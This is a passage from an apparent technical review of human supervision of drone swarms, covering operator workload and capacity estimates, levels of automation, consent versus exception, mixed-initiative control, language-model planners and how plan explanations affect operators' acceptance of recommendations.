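The commanders also had a crew to watch for danger in the field, swap batteries, revive neutralised drones and run the central program, and a team leader to pass on instructions. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes another OFFSET team that divided the work into five roles, including a "swarm health engineer". Its commander planned the mission, and a separate swarm operator sat at the controls. "One person" in these exercises means one person giving the orders, so a company estimating its wage costs would need to include the rest of the crew.

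Many of the robots were virtual. On the main days of measurement, a single commander had between 81 and 93 real robots available, and the total passed 100 only when virtual ones were included. Virtual robots never jam and always carry out their orders, so they produce fewer of the problems that drove workload up. They did add one problem, because commanders had to avoid launching a real drone by mistake while colleagues were standing among the real ones. The available robots were also not all working at once. On 16 November the commander sent out 74 different real robots while the visitors watched, and many soon dropped out because markers had neutralised them.

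The shift with the most robots cannot show how many one person can supervise, because two commanders divided the team's half of the town between them. The researchers recorded workload for only one of them, who was never overloaded. The other, who launched the mission plans, later reported a higher workload than usual.

Adams and colleagues could not fit an eye tracker inside the headset, so for visual workload they used a constant average from a model of one person supervising one drone. They expect vision to be a main source of workload for a swarm commander, but a constant does not rise when the display fills with robots, so the estimates may have missed some overload. However, stress seems to have inflated the estimates of physical workload, so some of the recorded overload may not have been real. The true share could be higher or lower than 3 per cent.

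The study also measured how hard the commanders worked, not how well they supervised. It did not count the problems they missed or record how long robots waited for help, which Cummings and Mitchell found to be the largest loss. Adams told the university that overload lasted "just for a few minutes at a time", but the drones in the exercise had batteries for 10 to 20 minutes, so a few minutes could be a quarter of a flight. The number has been cited without these conditions, though Grosvenor and colleagues do mention the repeated overload when they cite it in their 2026 paper.

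### Why grouping breaks the formula

Fan-out assumes that the operator deals with drones one at a time. If the rescue worker spends 20 seconds on a play that sends out 20 drones, she spends one second per drone. With a neglect time of 120 seconds, the formula then gives 120/1 + 1 = 121 drones. This answer is useless because when one drone has a failing motor, she will still take as long as ever to deal with it.

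In a swarm, two things need her attention: groups, which need new orders, and *exceptions*, the cases that the software cannot resolve. The share of her time that they take up is roughly:

(groups × time per order ÷ time between orders) + (drones × time per exception ÷ time between exceptions for one drone)

If an operator supervises 60 drones in three groups, and each group needs a 30-second order every five minutes, orders take up 3 × 30/300 = 30 per cent of her time. If each drone also produces one exception an hour and each exception takes 40 seconds, exceptions take up another 60 × 40/3,600 = 67 per cent, so she is busy 97 per cent of the time. Halving the time each order takes would reduce this only to 82 per cent, while halving the number of exceptions would reduce it to 63 per cent, below the 70 per cent limit.

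Better commands can therefore still leave the operator with most of her work. With *UAV-SwarmAgent* (2026), an operator can type one sentence about checking some houses for fire, and the software sends out up to five drones and returns pictures and locations of possible incidents. She doesn't have to enter waypoints for each drone, but she still has to look at the pictures, and the number of pictures depends on the houses and the detector.

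Operators controlling robots as a group must also handle exceptions individually. To help a blocked robot, an OFFSET commander had to find it, learn what it was doing and give it a separate order. Perkins (2025), in *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams*, found that controlling robots in groups is necessary at large scale but makes individual robots harder to see and direct. His extended model covers groups as well as single robots, and across three experiments it predicted capacity better than the older formulas. The model still requires measurements of the particular robots and operators.

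The average above does not show that exceptions tend to occur together. On 17 November, older drones of one model began falling soon after take-off, most likely because of the wind. The commander had to try to call back every drone of that model at once, just after several minutes without position reports.

### When the size of the swarm changes

Drones also leave a swarm to recharge and join it from elsewhere, so the operator may have eight to watch one moment and sixteen the next. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues tested whether the change itself affects the operator in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (2026). They showed 34 people a series of seven-second clips of simulated drones in four colours. In each clip one drone vanished, and the viewer had to name its colour and rate the mental workload from 1 to 7.

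In the first study, 16 people watched clips of a swarm of 4 to 20 drones, whose size changed by at most two drones from one clip to the next. After a small increase, people generally rated their workload the same as or lower than when the swarm had already been that size. After a small decrease, they rated it the same or higher. The researchers call this a *workload residue*, meaning that the effort of watching the larger swarm lingers for a while. Accuracy hardly changed.

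The second study, with 18 people and up to 24 drones, included changes of up to 16 drones at a time. The pattern in the ratings reappeared when the number of drones changed by four and faded for changes of eight or more. But with changes of eight, accuracy fell after every increase and improved after every decrease. One participant said that going from few drones to many "increased my stress and decreased performance".

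Hunt and colleagues explain the fading pattern as a mental reset, in which a large change wipes out the effect of what came before. This explanation needs a new test because their third hypothesis changed between versions. In their April preprint, they predicted that larger jumps would push workload further from normal. In the published version, they predict that larger jumps bring it back towards normal, which is what the data showed. They report the hypothesis as supported in both versions. They also suggest that designers could use large changes to "shock" operators out of the residual effect. But in their data, a large increase made people less accurate, so adding drones a few at a time seems better.

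Watching coloured dots for seven seconds is very different from running a mission, and Hunt and colleagues point out that software could flag a missing drone automatically. The result is still relevant to capacity planning because the same number of drones can be harder to supervise depending on what happened a moment earlier. An operator who has eight drones and takes over eight more from a colleague in difficulty is worse placed than one who has had all sixteen from the start.

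### Estimating capacity from the worst credible minute

In *Effectiveness of Human-Autonomy Teams in UAV Operations*, five of six operators broke airspace rules when they managed more than one ScanEagle, a small fixed-wing surveillance drone. They found it hard to handle two or more errors at once and struggled to avoid tunnel vision while fixing one. A sound estimate therefore starts from the operator's workload in the worst minute that could reasonably happen, and uses the average workload only as a check.

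1. List the events that need a person, and mark those that can hit several drones together. Wind, a failed radio network, a closed airspace and a software fault are the obvious candidates. Operating records will show how many drones each has affected, and an event that has happened once in a season is credible.
2. Measure how long operators take to notice each event and how long they take to deal with one drone. Use people like those who will do the job, in the middle of other work, and take the slow end of their times. In Cummings and Mitchell's experiment the interaction waits averaged 81.5 seconds with a standard deviation of 57.6, so an average would have hidden many much longer ones.
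3. Find out how long each drone can safely hover, circle or fly on without an answer.
4. Put the events together as they would really fall. Include the colleague who asks a question, and start the minute after a quiet spell or a sudden increase in the fleet.
5. Add up the queue. The last drone has to wait while the operator notices the event and deals with every drone ahead of it. The capacity is the largest fleet in which she finishes with each drone before its safe waiting time runs out.
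6. Check the ordinary workload as well, and reduce the fleet if the operator would be busy for more than 70 per cent of the time.

Suppose each drone in an inspection fleet needs 20 seconds of attention every ten minutes. The basic formula gives 600/20 + 1 = 31 drones, and the 70 per cent limit reduces that to 21. Now suppose a gust leaves a third of the fleet unable to continue, and each affected drone can hover safely for two minutes. A slow operator takes 20 seconds to notice the problem and then 30 seconds to redirect each drone. She can redirect three drones in 110 seconds, but a fourth would bring the total to 140. She can therefore supervise at most nine drones, since a third of them would need redirecting.

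If the drones could hover safely for five minutes, she would have time for nine of them, which corresponds to a fleet of 27. Her ordinary workload would then limit the fleet to 21.

Changing the order of the queue can also help. *Cooperative Queuing Policies for Effective Human-Multi-Robot Interaction* (2018) describes robots that decide whether a problem is worth interrupting the operator for. This cut the team's idle time by up to 68 per cent compared with first come, first served. However, a drone may be wrong not to interrupt the operator, so the list of events should include problems that drones leave unreported.

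A single play that lands every affected drone could remove the queue. The company should then repeat the calculation for the drones that do not respond to the play, since the operator will have to find them before dealing with them.

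## Deciding which choices stay with the operator

The number of drones one person can supervise depends on how often they need her input, which in turn depends on the choices the designer has left to her. The designer has to decide which choices to leave to her separately for each function, as in the JARUS method. The rescue worker's six drones keep a safe distance from each other without her help, propose battery swaps and wait for her answer, and have no part in deciding when to give up the search. A single rating of the fleet's autonomy would therefore be of little use.

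### Levels and functions of automation

Sheridan and Verplank proposed the best-known scale of automation in 1978, for undersea vehicles. At level 1 the computer offers no help. It lists the options at level 2, narrows them down at level 3 and recommends one at level 4. At level 5 it carries out its recommendation if the person approves, at level 6 it gives her a limited time to veto it, and at level 7 it acts and then informs her. Above that it informs her less and less, and at level 10 it acts and ignores her.

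The scale works well for one decision at a time. In 2000 Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens extended it by separating four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying the action out. A designer can automate each to a different level. *What to Automate* therefore distinguishes the type of automation, which is the part of a person's thinking that the machine supports, from the level, which is how much of that part the machine controls.

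In the example of the warm shape under the trees, the drone gathers the picture by itself, and the detector analyses it and marks a possible person. The rescue worker chooses whether to send the drone lower for a second look, and if she does, it flies the descent by itself. Three functions are highly automated, but the choice is hardly automated. Another system might have her search the raw pictures and let the drones choose when to descend. It could have the same average automation score, but it would give her more work and put the people on the ground in more danger.

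According to *Teammates Instead of Tools*, Parasuraman and his colleagues suggested high levels of automation for gathering and analysing information, and lower levels for choosing and acting when mistakes would have serious consequences. This is a sensible starting point, but automated analysis can take choices away from the operator. If the detector marks a picture as empty, she never sees it and can't decide whether to send help.

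### Consent and exception

Under *management by consent*, the automation acts only after the operator approves. Under *management by exception*, it acts unless she vetoes the action in time. The difference matters most when she does not respond. If she spends two minutes on a picture while a proposed transfer of a strip to another drone awaits her answer, the strip goes unsearched for those two minutes under consent, whereas the transfer goes ahead under exception. Consent therefore suits actions that can safely wait, and exception suits those where a delay would do more harm than an occasional mistake.

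Management by consent takes some of the operator's attention for every action, and it fails when requests come so fast that she approves them unread. Management by exception saves time only on the actions she does not check, because checking an announced action properly takes as long as it would under consent. She can also miss the chance to veto an action. If she looks at a picture for 40 seconds, a 30-second veto period that starts at the same moment will end before she looks up.

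In the experiment that *Teammates Instead of Tools* describes, 41 people each supervised four simulated drones that were looking for soldiers along possible convoy routes. Everyone flew four five-minute missions, one with each of these arrangements:

- *Manual*: the drones photographed possible targets, and the participant labelled each one as friendly, enemy or neutral.
- *Advice*: the software suggested a label, and the participant entered one.
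- *Consent*: the software filled in the label, and the participant confirmed or changed it.
- *Veto*: the software labelled and confirmed the target, and the participant could go back and change it.

The drones were right about 92 per cent of the time, both in finding targets and in labelling them. The two higher levels, consent and veto, improved performance and lowered stress and workload, with no significant difference between them on these measures. But participants were more complacent under veto. They left more wrong labels uncorrected than under consent, and they found fewer of the targets that the drones had missed than they did in manual missions.

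Advice brought no significant improvement over manual work. One participant explained that they still had to check the picture, so it "still feels like manual". A recommendation is unlikely to save the operator much time if she still has to do all the same steps.

Under the veto in this experiment, participants could correct a label at any point in the mission, but they still missed more errors than under consent. Being able to reverse an action is of little use if nobody goes back to check it. An older study by Ruff and colleagues, which the paper summarises, also found the best performance under consent. In Cummings and Mitchell's experiment, capacity fell least under exception, but the drones there were waiting for orders to fire, whereas labels on a map can wait for approval.

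### Delegation by plays

The operator can hand over a whole piece of work by calling a play, one of the named group behaviours that OFFSET commanders used. When the rescue worker calls a gully search, she can add conditions, such as starting at the north end or staying above 40 metres. She therefore decides how much to delegate each time she calls a play, whereas under consent and exception the designer has usually decided this in advance.

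An operator can call a play in only a few seconds if it fits the situation. Most of the effort comes earlier, when someone writes the play and the operator learns what it includes. Plays fail when they do not fit the situation. For example, a building survey that works well on an empty house may bring a drone down beside a firefighter on the roof. When the operator approved the survey, she also approved that descent, which she may not have thought about. A designer can prevent this by making the play pause for her consent before the drone descends.

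### How often the operator should review the plan

Once software plans the whole mission, the designer must also decide how often to interrupt the operator with a better plan. Cummings, Clare and Hart (2010), in *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, tested three rates of interruption. In their simulation, one person supervised several different vehicles that searched for moving targets, tracked them and destroyed the hostile ones. The operator chose the tasks for the plan, and the vehicles then divided them by auction, each bidding according to how much a task would improve its own schedule.

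The software could produce a better plan about every ten seconds, but the researchers limited it to prompting operators every 30, 45 or 120 seconds, using a green button and a sound. Faster prompting raised workload and lowered performance. Operators who ignored the prompts and rapidly replanned on their own also increased their workload and used the vehicles less effectively.

In *The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control*, Cummings, How and colleagues looked more closely at who had followed the prompts. Only nine of the 31 participants had consistently reviewed the plans when asked, and they changed about 30 per cent of them. The researchers compared these nine with one perfectly obedient operator, who accepted every plan immediately in 27 further runs and never asked for a search of a particular area.

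The nine found between 20 and 50 per cent more targets, depending on the prompting rate. They also covered up to 30 per cent more ground, but not when prompts came every 120 seconds. They were no better at tracking targets or destroying hostile ones. The software kept track of targets 79 to 99 per cent of the time without their help. They were busy only 44 per cent of the time.

These gains show what good operators can add, but we can infer little from them about average ones, because the comparison includes only the nine best performers and leaves out the other 22. The nine could also send vehicles to search places they thought promising, which may have helped more than their changes to the schedule. The results still support a division of work in which people decide where to look and software works out which vehicle goes there and when.

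Letting operators choose how often they are prompted seems an obvious improvement. In *Assessing operator strategies for real-time replanning of multiple unmanned vehicles*, Clare, Maere and Cummings (2012) gave 29 people a dial to set the interval between prompts, from one second to six minutes, or switch the prompts off. Each person completed three 15-minute sessions, with starting intervals of 30, 45 and 120 seconds.

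Participants used the dial in 54 of the 87 sessions, but many stayed close to the starting point. The median average settings for the three starting rates were 30, 45 and 93 seconds. Sessions that started at 30 seconds had the fewest targets found and the worst tracking, although participants could have slowed the prompts immediately. The dial evened out workload across the three starting rates but did not improve overall performance. The designer's default therefore matters a great deal even when the operator can change it.

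A missed prompt did little immediate harm in these experiments, because the vehicles carried on with the last plan the operator had approved. They could also swap tasks among themselves if something changed. If they had stopped and waited for her instead, each missed prompt would have done much more harm.

### Mixed initiative and adaptive automation

So far the division of work has stayed fixed throughout a mission. *Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming* (2018) warns that this can leave the operator overloaded or with too little to do. It sorts the flexible alternatives by who decides on a change. The person decides in *adjustable* autonomy, the software decides in *adaptive* autonomy, and both have a say in *mixed initiative*.

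*Trust of Humans in Supervisory Control of Swarm Robots* (Nam, Li and colleagues, 2018) compared a mixed-initiative swarm with manual and fully autonomous ones. Twenty people each supervised 32 simulated robots searching for 100 hidden targets in an area 200 metres by 200 metres. Each person completed three five-minute trials with each type of swarm. In manual trials, the participant set the swarm's heading with a mouse. In autonomous trials, a search algorithm set the heading and the participant could only watch.

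In mixed trials, control of the swarm could switch between the participant and the algorithm. If the swarm had found three targets or fewer in the last 15 seconds, the display showed an alert. If this continued for ten seconds, the software recommended a switch, then made it automatically after a ten-second countdown. The participant could switch control at any time and reverse an automatic switch.

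| | Manual | Mixed initiative | Autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average targets found | 74.3 | 66.4 | 55.6 |
| Average trust during the trial (−10 to +10) | 5.1 | 4.0 | 2.6 |
| Workload | High | High | Significantly lower than either |

Nam and colleagues conclude that mixed initiative balances trust against workload without much loss of performance. But their participants found eight fewer targets with mixed initiative than with manual control, and their workload was not clearly lower.

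The trigger may be part of the problem. Finding 66 targets in five minutes is an average of 3.3 every 15 seconds, so an ordinary stretch of searching would often have set off the alert. On average, the software forced about five switches and participants made 6.5, nearly all after a recommendation. Many of these switches may have been responses to normal variation. A better trigger would compare the number of targets the swarm finds with the number expected from the area.

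The researchers also found that participants' trust followed the swarm's performance more closely when they were only watching, and took this as a sign of better situation awareness. But the average correlation was 0.14, which accounts for less than two per cent of the variation in trust, so the finding is weak support for taking control away from the operator.

Adaptive automation usually responds to the operator's workload. The software might estimate her workload from her heart rate or the number of waiting requests, take over battery swaps when she is overloaded, and return them later. She doesn't have to ask for help, but she must know who is handling the swaps at any moment. If the software returns them while she is reading a message, a drone may wait for her answer while she thinks the software is still handling the swaps.

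The estimate may also be wrong, as some of the OFFSET estimates may have been. If the software uses the same threshold for taking work away and giving it back, taking work away lowers the estimate, and the software immediately returns the work. Separate thresholds prevent this, and the software can also wait for the operator to accept a task before returning it. *Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming* recommends also checking mission performance, since a change that makes the operator less busy may not help the mission.

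Software could also respond to the operator's trust. Nam, Walker and colleagues (2020), in *Models of Trust in Human Control of Swarms*, built models that predict this trust with up to 39.6 per cent less error than an earlier model. But a prediction of trust is not enough to decide how the software should respond. An operator who distrusts a failing detector is right to do so, and the software should not try to restore her trust.

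### Performance after the automation fails

More automation usually helps as long as the automation works. In a 2014 meta-analysis, Onnasch and colleagues tested whether more automation also makes failures worse. They used 18 experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation. They ranked the conditions in each experiment from least to most automated and correlated the ranks with how well people did. A correlation of +1 would mean more automation always went with a better result, and −1 would mean it always went with a worse one.

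Routine performance tended to be better with more automation, with an average correlation of +0.51 across 16 experiments. But performance tended to be worse after the automation broke down and people had to do the task themselves (−0.34, across nine experiments). Situation awareness also tended to fall as automation increased (−0.29). Workload fell too, but that result narrowly missed statistical significance.

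The trade-off looked much steeper in six experiments where the more automated condition helped to choose an action and the less automated one only supplied or analysed information. In these experiments, the correlations were +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a failure. Onnasch and colleagues therefore advise keeping people involved in choosing actions wherever they may have to take over. The advice is plausible, but the experiment-by-experiment results show that only two of the six measured performance after a failure, so the −0.90 correlation is not enough evidence for a design rule.

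Jamieson and Skraaning find the criteria for selecting the 18 experiments reasonable, but they doubt that such data can predict how people will perform with any fairly complex system. They argue that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones and behave in ways that nobody can deduce from simple tasks. A drone operator can't take back the flying of six drones at once, whereas people in most of these experiments could take back a single task when the automation failed. The trade-off applies more directly to work the rescue worker could resume, such as choosing where to search.

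### How much direct control to keep

The strongest reason to give the operator more control is that she has information the software lacks. A planner can take into account only what its designers included. If the walker's brother tells her that the walker always heads for water, she can use this at once. If she can mark the streams as the next places to search, she doesn't need to steer a drone. The nine good operators in the study by Cummings and colleagues improved the search in roughly this way.

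Responsibility is another reason to leave some choices with the operator. The law holds someone responsible for the flight, and it seems unfair to blame her for choices she never made. But asking her to approve hundreds of actions does not solve this if she has no time to consider them. It is often fairer to let her approve a rule beforehand, such as how close drones may come to people, and to hold the designer responsible for whether the drones obey it.

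An operator who never chooses search areas will probably do it badly when the planner fails. That is also a good reason to leave the choice with her on ordinary days, or to have her practise it in exercises. The need for practice doesn't justify having her fly the drones by hand, because she could not fly six at once however skilled she was.

The main argument for giving the operator less control is that operators respond too slowly, but this applies only to decisions that have to be made in seconds. Two drones 100 metres apart, flying straight at each other at 10 metres a second each, will collide in five seconds, and no operator will notice, understand and resolve that in time. Many of the important choices in a search, though, allow minutes.

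Operators can also worsen a swarm's performance by intervening too much. Walker, Nunnally and colleagues (2013), in *Levels of Automation for Human Influence of Robot Swarms*, let people choose between a swarm that spread out by itself and one that went where they sent it. In environments with many obstacles and narrow passages, some human direction was necessary, but beyond a certain point, more direction made performance worse.

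How much harm an operator does by interfering depends on how good the automation is. In the experiment by Nam and colleagues, people who constantly steered the swarm beat the algorithm by almost 19 targets. Before restricting the operator, a designer should show that the software does better without her in the kind of terrain where she will use it.

### What language-model planners change

*Agentic AI for Safety-critical Multi-drone Systems* (Merritt, Jarabo-Peñas et al., 2026) describes two projects that use language models to plan for fleets of drones. NAMUR is for search and rescue and firefighting, and PERSIST is for routine monitoring and security at industrial sites. The paper draws on earlier design work and prototype tests with Danish and Spanish emergency services, and on work with security staff at a power plant.

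These practitioners wanted drones that could carry on without constant attention, but they also wanted to understand what the drones were doing. The system had to be easy to learn and fit their own procedures. Merritt and colleagues conclude that routine progress should be highly automated, with clear points for a person to step in before high-stakes actions. They do not give a fixed list of those actions, and plan to work out with the practitioners which ones must have explicit authorisation.

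Approval should work differently in an emergency than at a power plant. In an emergency, the commander needs to confirm actions immediately and know who to refer them to. Power plant staff can approve a routine in advance, then need to know at the end of a shift what the drones did and what remains unresolved.

The prototype divides the work among five language-model agents. A coordinator interprets the operator's command and splits it into smaller tasks. One agent looks up places such as "the eastern tree line" on a map, another keeps track of scheduled tasks, and a third selects drones and requests their movements. The fifth summarises what has happened, so the operator can follow a command about drone 5 with "now, move it to the nearest safe landing zone". Ordinary software calculates the distances and carries out the movements. The operator previews every movement request and must confirm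 it before the drones act.

When the operator gives a spoken command instead of picking a place on a map with a mouse, a language model has to infer which place she meant, for example which group of trees. It can choose the wrong one even if every later calculation is correct. The preview therefore needs to show the chosen place and drones on the map, because a restatement of her words would look right even when the model had misinterpreted them.

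A scheduled command may no longer be appropriate when it runs. Suppose she tells the system at noon to bring all the drones home at 18:00. That was sensible at noon, but at 18:00 one of them may be hovering over an injured walker. If she would not want a command to run automatically in changed circumstances, the software should ask her to confirm it when it is due.

Having the operator confirm every movement is cautious for a prototype, but the practitioners want drones that need little attention. With six drones replanning every few minutes, the operator would again get so many requests that approval would become meaningless. For a larger fleet, it would be better if the operator approved a search area and its limits, then let the drones move freely inside it. Merritt and colleagues have shown the system controlling real drones and ground robots, but their position paper does not report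 how often the models misinterpreted commands or how often operators caught the errors.

### Six decisions in a search for a missing person

In the rescue worker's search, a designer has to divide at least six decisions between the operator and the drones. If the law reserves a decision for a person, a person has to make it. For the others, it helps to ask how much time there is, whether a mistake can be undone, and whether the operator or the drones have the information needed.

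| Decision | Time available | If it goes wrong | Who has the information | Allocation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance | Seconds | Cannot be undone | The drones, except about aircraft they cannot detect | The drones act alone; the operator can order them all to clear an area |
| Routes | Minutes | Costs search time | Software knows distances and batteries; the operator knows about the walker | Software plans; the operator approves changes in which areas come first |
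| Battery swaps | A few minutes | A poor swap can be undone; an empty battery cannot | Mostly the software | The drone returns by itself; its strip passes to another drone unless the operator vetoes it |
| Image classification | Minutes | A false alarm costs time; a missed walker may die | The detector and the operator | The detector sorts; the operator judges what it marks |
| Descent near people | Usually minutes, because the drone can hover | May injure someone | The drone knows distances; the operator knows who is there | The operator approves the descent; the drone can break it off alone |
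| Ending the search | Minutes to hours | May cost the walker's life | People, much of it outside the system | The commander of the rescue decides |

The operator would be too slow to prevent collisions between the drones, but she may hear on the radio about a helicopter that they cannot detect. She needs one command that moves the drones out of the area immediately, without having to check a preview or select drones from a list.

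The planner can choose and change flight paths freely within an area the operator has approved. It should get her approval before searching the northern slope ahead of the stream, because that choice depends on where the walker is likely to be. If she does not answer, the drones should carry on with the last approved plan. Proposals every 30 seconds would probably be too frequent, given how operators performed at that rate in the experiments, so the software should save them up unless something urgent happens.

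A battery swap involves two decisions. A drone that is about to run out of power has to fly home, and asking permission would only add risk. Choosing which drone takes over its strip is less urgent, and the choice is easy to change. If no drone is free, however, part of the valley will go unsearched, and the operator should decide which part. The software should also stagger the launches, since six drones that take off together with equal batteries will all need replacing at the same time.

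Images are harder to allocate, because she cannot look at them all. At five seconds each, 10,000 pictures would take her almost 14 hours. The detector described earlier would reduce these to about 109 alerts, which would take 36 minutes at 20 seconds each. It would miss one of the ten pictures that show the walker, which does not matter if she sees him in any of the other nine. But if he is lying under thick trees, they may cause the detector to miss him in all ten. The drones should therefore fly over forest again from another angle, and a colleague can check a sample of the rejected pictures.

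A drone must get the operator's consent before descending near people, because it can hover safely while it waits and she may know that a ground team is about to arrive. If she doesn't answer, it should stay where it is. It must be able to climb away again without her approval. A failing motor may leave no time to ask, so before the search begins she should mark places where the drones must not land.

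Ending the search is the easiest decision to allocate and should be the furthest from automation. The software can show which ground the drones have covered and how well the detector works there, but it has no information about how warmly the walker was dressed or whether his car has turned up in the next valley. Recalling every drone before a storm is a separate decision, which the operator can make quickly without ending the search.

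This allocation should leave the operator enough time, at least on average. Suppose that in two hours she judges 109 alerts at 20 seconds each, reviews 12 changes of plan at 30 seconds each, approves six descents at a minute each and glances at 29 battery swaps for five seconds each. These tasks would take about 51 minutes, or 42 per cent of her time. If she had to approve each swap, at 20 seconds each, the share would rise to 48 per cent.

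Pictures take up more than two-thirds of the total, so a detector with fewer false alarms would help her more than removing any of the approvals. The pictures will also tend to arrive in bursts, such as when a drone crosses sun-warmed rock. Leaving them in the queue doesn't put a drone at risk, but the walker may need help quickly, so the software should first show her pictures from the places where the walker is most likely to be.

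## Explaining a plan that the automation recommends

When planning software proposes sending drones to a new area, the rescue worker must accept or reject the plan. She should reject it if it fails to account for something relevant, but the proposal alone doesn't show her what it was based on. If she had to work out the whole plan again herself, she would hardly need the software. A good explanation lets her check only the few facts that determine whether she should accept the plan.

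*Transparency* is how far the interface lets the operator understand what the automation is doing, why, and what it expects to happen. It should help her accept good plans and reject bad ones, which is different from making her trust the software more. Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, point out that an operator who learns from the interface that the software is unreliable should trust it less.

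### The SAT model

Chen and colleagues, most of whom worked at the US Army Research Laboratory, proposed the *situation awareness-based agent transparency* model, or SAT. An "agent" here is software or a robot that pursues goals with some independence. The model has three levels, which correspond to perceiving, understanding and anticipating in situation awareness:

- *Level 1* covers the agent's current state, its goal and the action it proposes.
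- *Level 2* covers the reasoning behind the proposal, including constraints such as fuel and terrain.
- *Level 3* covers the predicted outcome, the likelihood of success and the uncertainty in both.

A designer can show any level without the others. Chen and colleagues suggest that the proposed action and its predicted outcome may be enough for an urgent decision.

Suppose a hiker reports shouting from a gully north of the search area. The software recommends sending drone 2 (plan A) and offers drone 5 as the alternative (plan B). The same recommendation looks different at each level.

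| Level | What the rescue worker reads |
|---|---|
| 1. State and intent | Plan A: drone 2 leaves strip 2 and searches the north gully. Its battery is at 60%. Plan B: drone 5 goes instead. |
| 2. Reasoning | Drone 2 can reach the gully in two minutes, drone 5 in five. Both have heat cameras. The planner ranked the drones by arrival time. |
| 3. Predicted outcome | Drone 2 should finish the gully by 14:50 and return with 20% battery. A third of strip 2 will stay unsearched until 15:10. |
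| 3. Uncertainty | The last wind report from the gully is an hour old. In strong gusts drone 2 would have to turn back early. Drone 5 is heavier and could carry on. |

Suppose a ground team has just radioed her that the gully is very gusty. With level 1 alone, she has no particular reason to connect this news with the choice of drone. The reasoning shows that the planner ranked the drones by arrival time, so she may realise that it ignored the wind, but only if she thinks of wind herself. The predicted outcome could even mislead her, because 14:50 looks firm but assumes light wind. With the statement about uncertainty, she can see that the radio message matters to the decision and choose plan B.

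### Choosing between two plans

In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016) tested the model on a choice of this kind. Participants directed a mixed group of unmanned vehicles, and for each mission an agent recommended one plan and offered a second. They completed three blocks of eight missions, using a different display for each block. In three missions per block, the second plan was better because the agent had not accounted for something in the commander's intent or the intelligence reports. Participants had received this information before the mission, in messages mixed with irrelevant ones.

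The first display gave only the basic plan. The second added the agent's reasoning about factors such as speed and coverage, in text and in a wheel-shaped graphic whose wedges represented the factors. The third also showed uncertainty, using semi-transparent wedges and statements such as "It is uncertain how fog will affect speed".

The rates of correct choices come from Bhaskara's 2017 review for Australia's defence research agency, *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact*. The figures for the basic plan are calculated from the improvements she reports, and the last column combines the rates for five right and three wrong recommendations.

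| Display | Accepted the recommendation when it was right | Rejected it when it was wrong | Correct choices overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic plan | About 76% | About 55% | About 68% |
| Plan and reasoning | 87% | 67% | About 80% |
| Plan, reasoning and uncertainty | 89% | 81% | About 86% |

People with the basic display did only slightly better than the 62.5 per cent they would have scored by accepting every recommendation. Seeing the reasoning helped them accept right recommendations and reject wrong ones. Seeing the uncertainty made almost no difference when the recommendation was right but helped a good deal when it was wrong. But each person saw only three wrong recommendations per display, so the 14-point gain amounts to less than half a mission per person.

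Mercado and colleagues found no increase in workload or response time. Participants trusted the agent's recommendations more with the fullest display than with the basic one, although the agent was wrong equally often with both. They also rejected more of its mistakes, which makes their higher trust less worrying than it would normally be. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) suggests that people may come to trust an imperfect agent because its display shows where it is unsure.

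Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues (2020), in *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance*, had participants defend a base with a mixed team of vehicles. With more transparency, they again made better choices and calibrated their trust better, without a significant rise in workload. This time they took longer to respond, probably because they had more to read.

It is less clear which information helped them. Stowers and colleagues describe their simplest display as a map of vehicles and proposed routes. The second display added reasoning, and the third added uncertainty. Bhaskara, who reviewed a 2016 report by the group, describes three displays that all included reasoning. The second added predicted success, and the third added uncertainty. She writes that participants rated the display with uncertainty the least usable, but that the report did not give enough detail to show whether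 the difference was significant.

### When the explanation contains the mistake

In Mercado's experiment, the information supporting each recommendation was always accurate, and the agent went wrong only because it lacked information the participant had. Shayne Loft's group at the University of Western Australia has studied a more difficult case, in which the software's own assessment contains a mistake that also appears in its explanation.

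In the group's task, a program called the Recommender advises which of two uninhabited vehicles to send on a mission. It compares how soon each would arrive, how much fuel it would use and how easily others could detect it. Rain and other conditions along the route change these values. When the Recommender gives wrong advice, it has left out one of these conditions or miscalculated its effect.

Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023), in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, tested whether transparency helps people cope with both less and more reliable advice. They told participants before each block how reliable the Recommender would be. According to a later paper, *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), the more transparent display reduced disuse and helped people reject wrong advice when reliability was low,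 but it did not reduce misuse when reliability was high. Gegoff and colleagues suspected that people who expected the advice to be right had not examined the explanation closely enough.

This result suggests that explanations may become a less reliable safety measure as the planner improves, because the operator may read them less carefully and be less likely to notice a rare bad plan.

In a further experiment in the 2024 paper, 131 students each completed 200 missions, half with a simple display and half with a fuller one. They had 25 seconds to choose a vehicle, and the Recommender was right 75 per cent of the time. The simple display showed how much weight each factor carried. The fuller one also showed which vehicle the Recommender rated better on each factor, with bar charts of its calculations and symbols for the conditions it had included. If the Recommender had missed some rain, the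 rain symbol would appear on the map but not above the bar.

With the fuller display, participants accepted correct advice more often, but they did not reject wrong advice any more often. They made correct decisions faster and reported slightly lower workload. They also rated the Recommender as more trustworthy and the display as more usable.

### Better discrimination or more acceptance

An operator can make more correct choices without getting better at recognising bad plans. Suppose a planner makes 100 recommendations, 75 of them right. With a plain display, she accepts 57 of the right ones and rejects 15 of the 25 wrong ones, for a total of 72 correct choices. A more persuasive display makes her more likely to accept any plan, so she accepts 66 of the right ones and rejects 10 of the wrong ones, for a total of 76.

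Her score has gone up by four, but she now lets through 15 wrong plans instead of ten. Her ability to tell right from wrong has hardly changed. To show that an explanation has improved her judgement, a designer needs to find that she accepts more right plans without accepting more wrong ones, or rejects more wrong plans without rejecting more right ones. (The section on testing reliance gives the calculation that separates discrimination from a general tendency to agree.)

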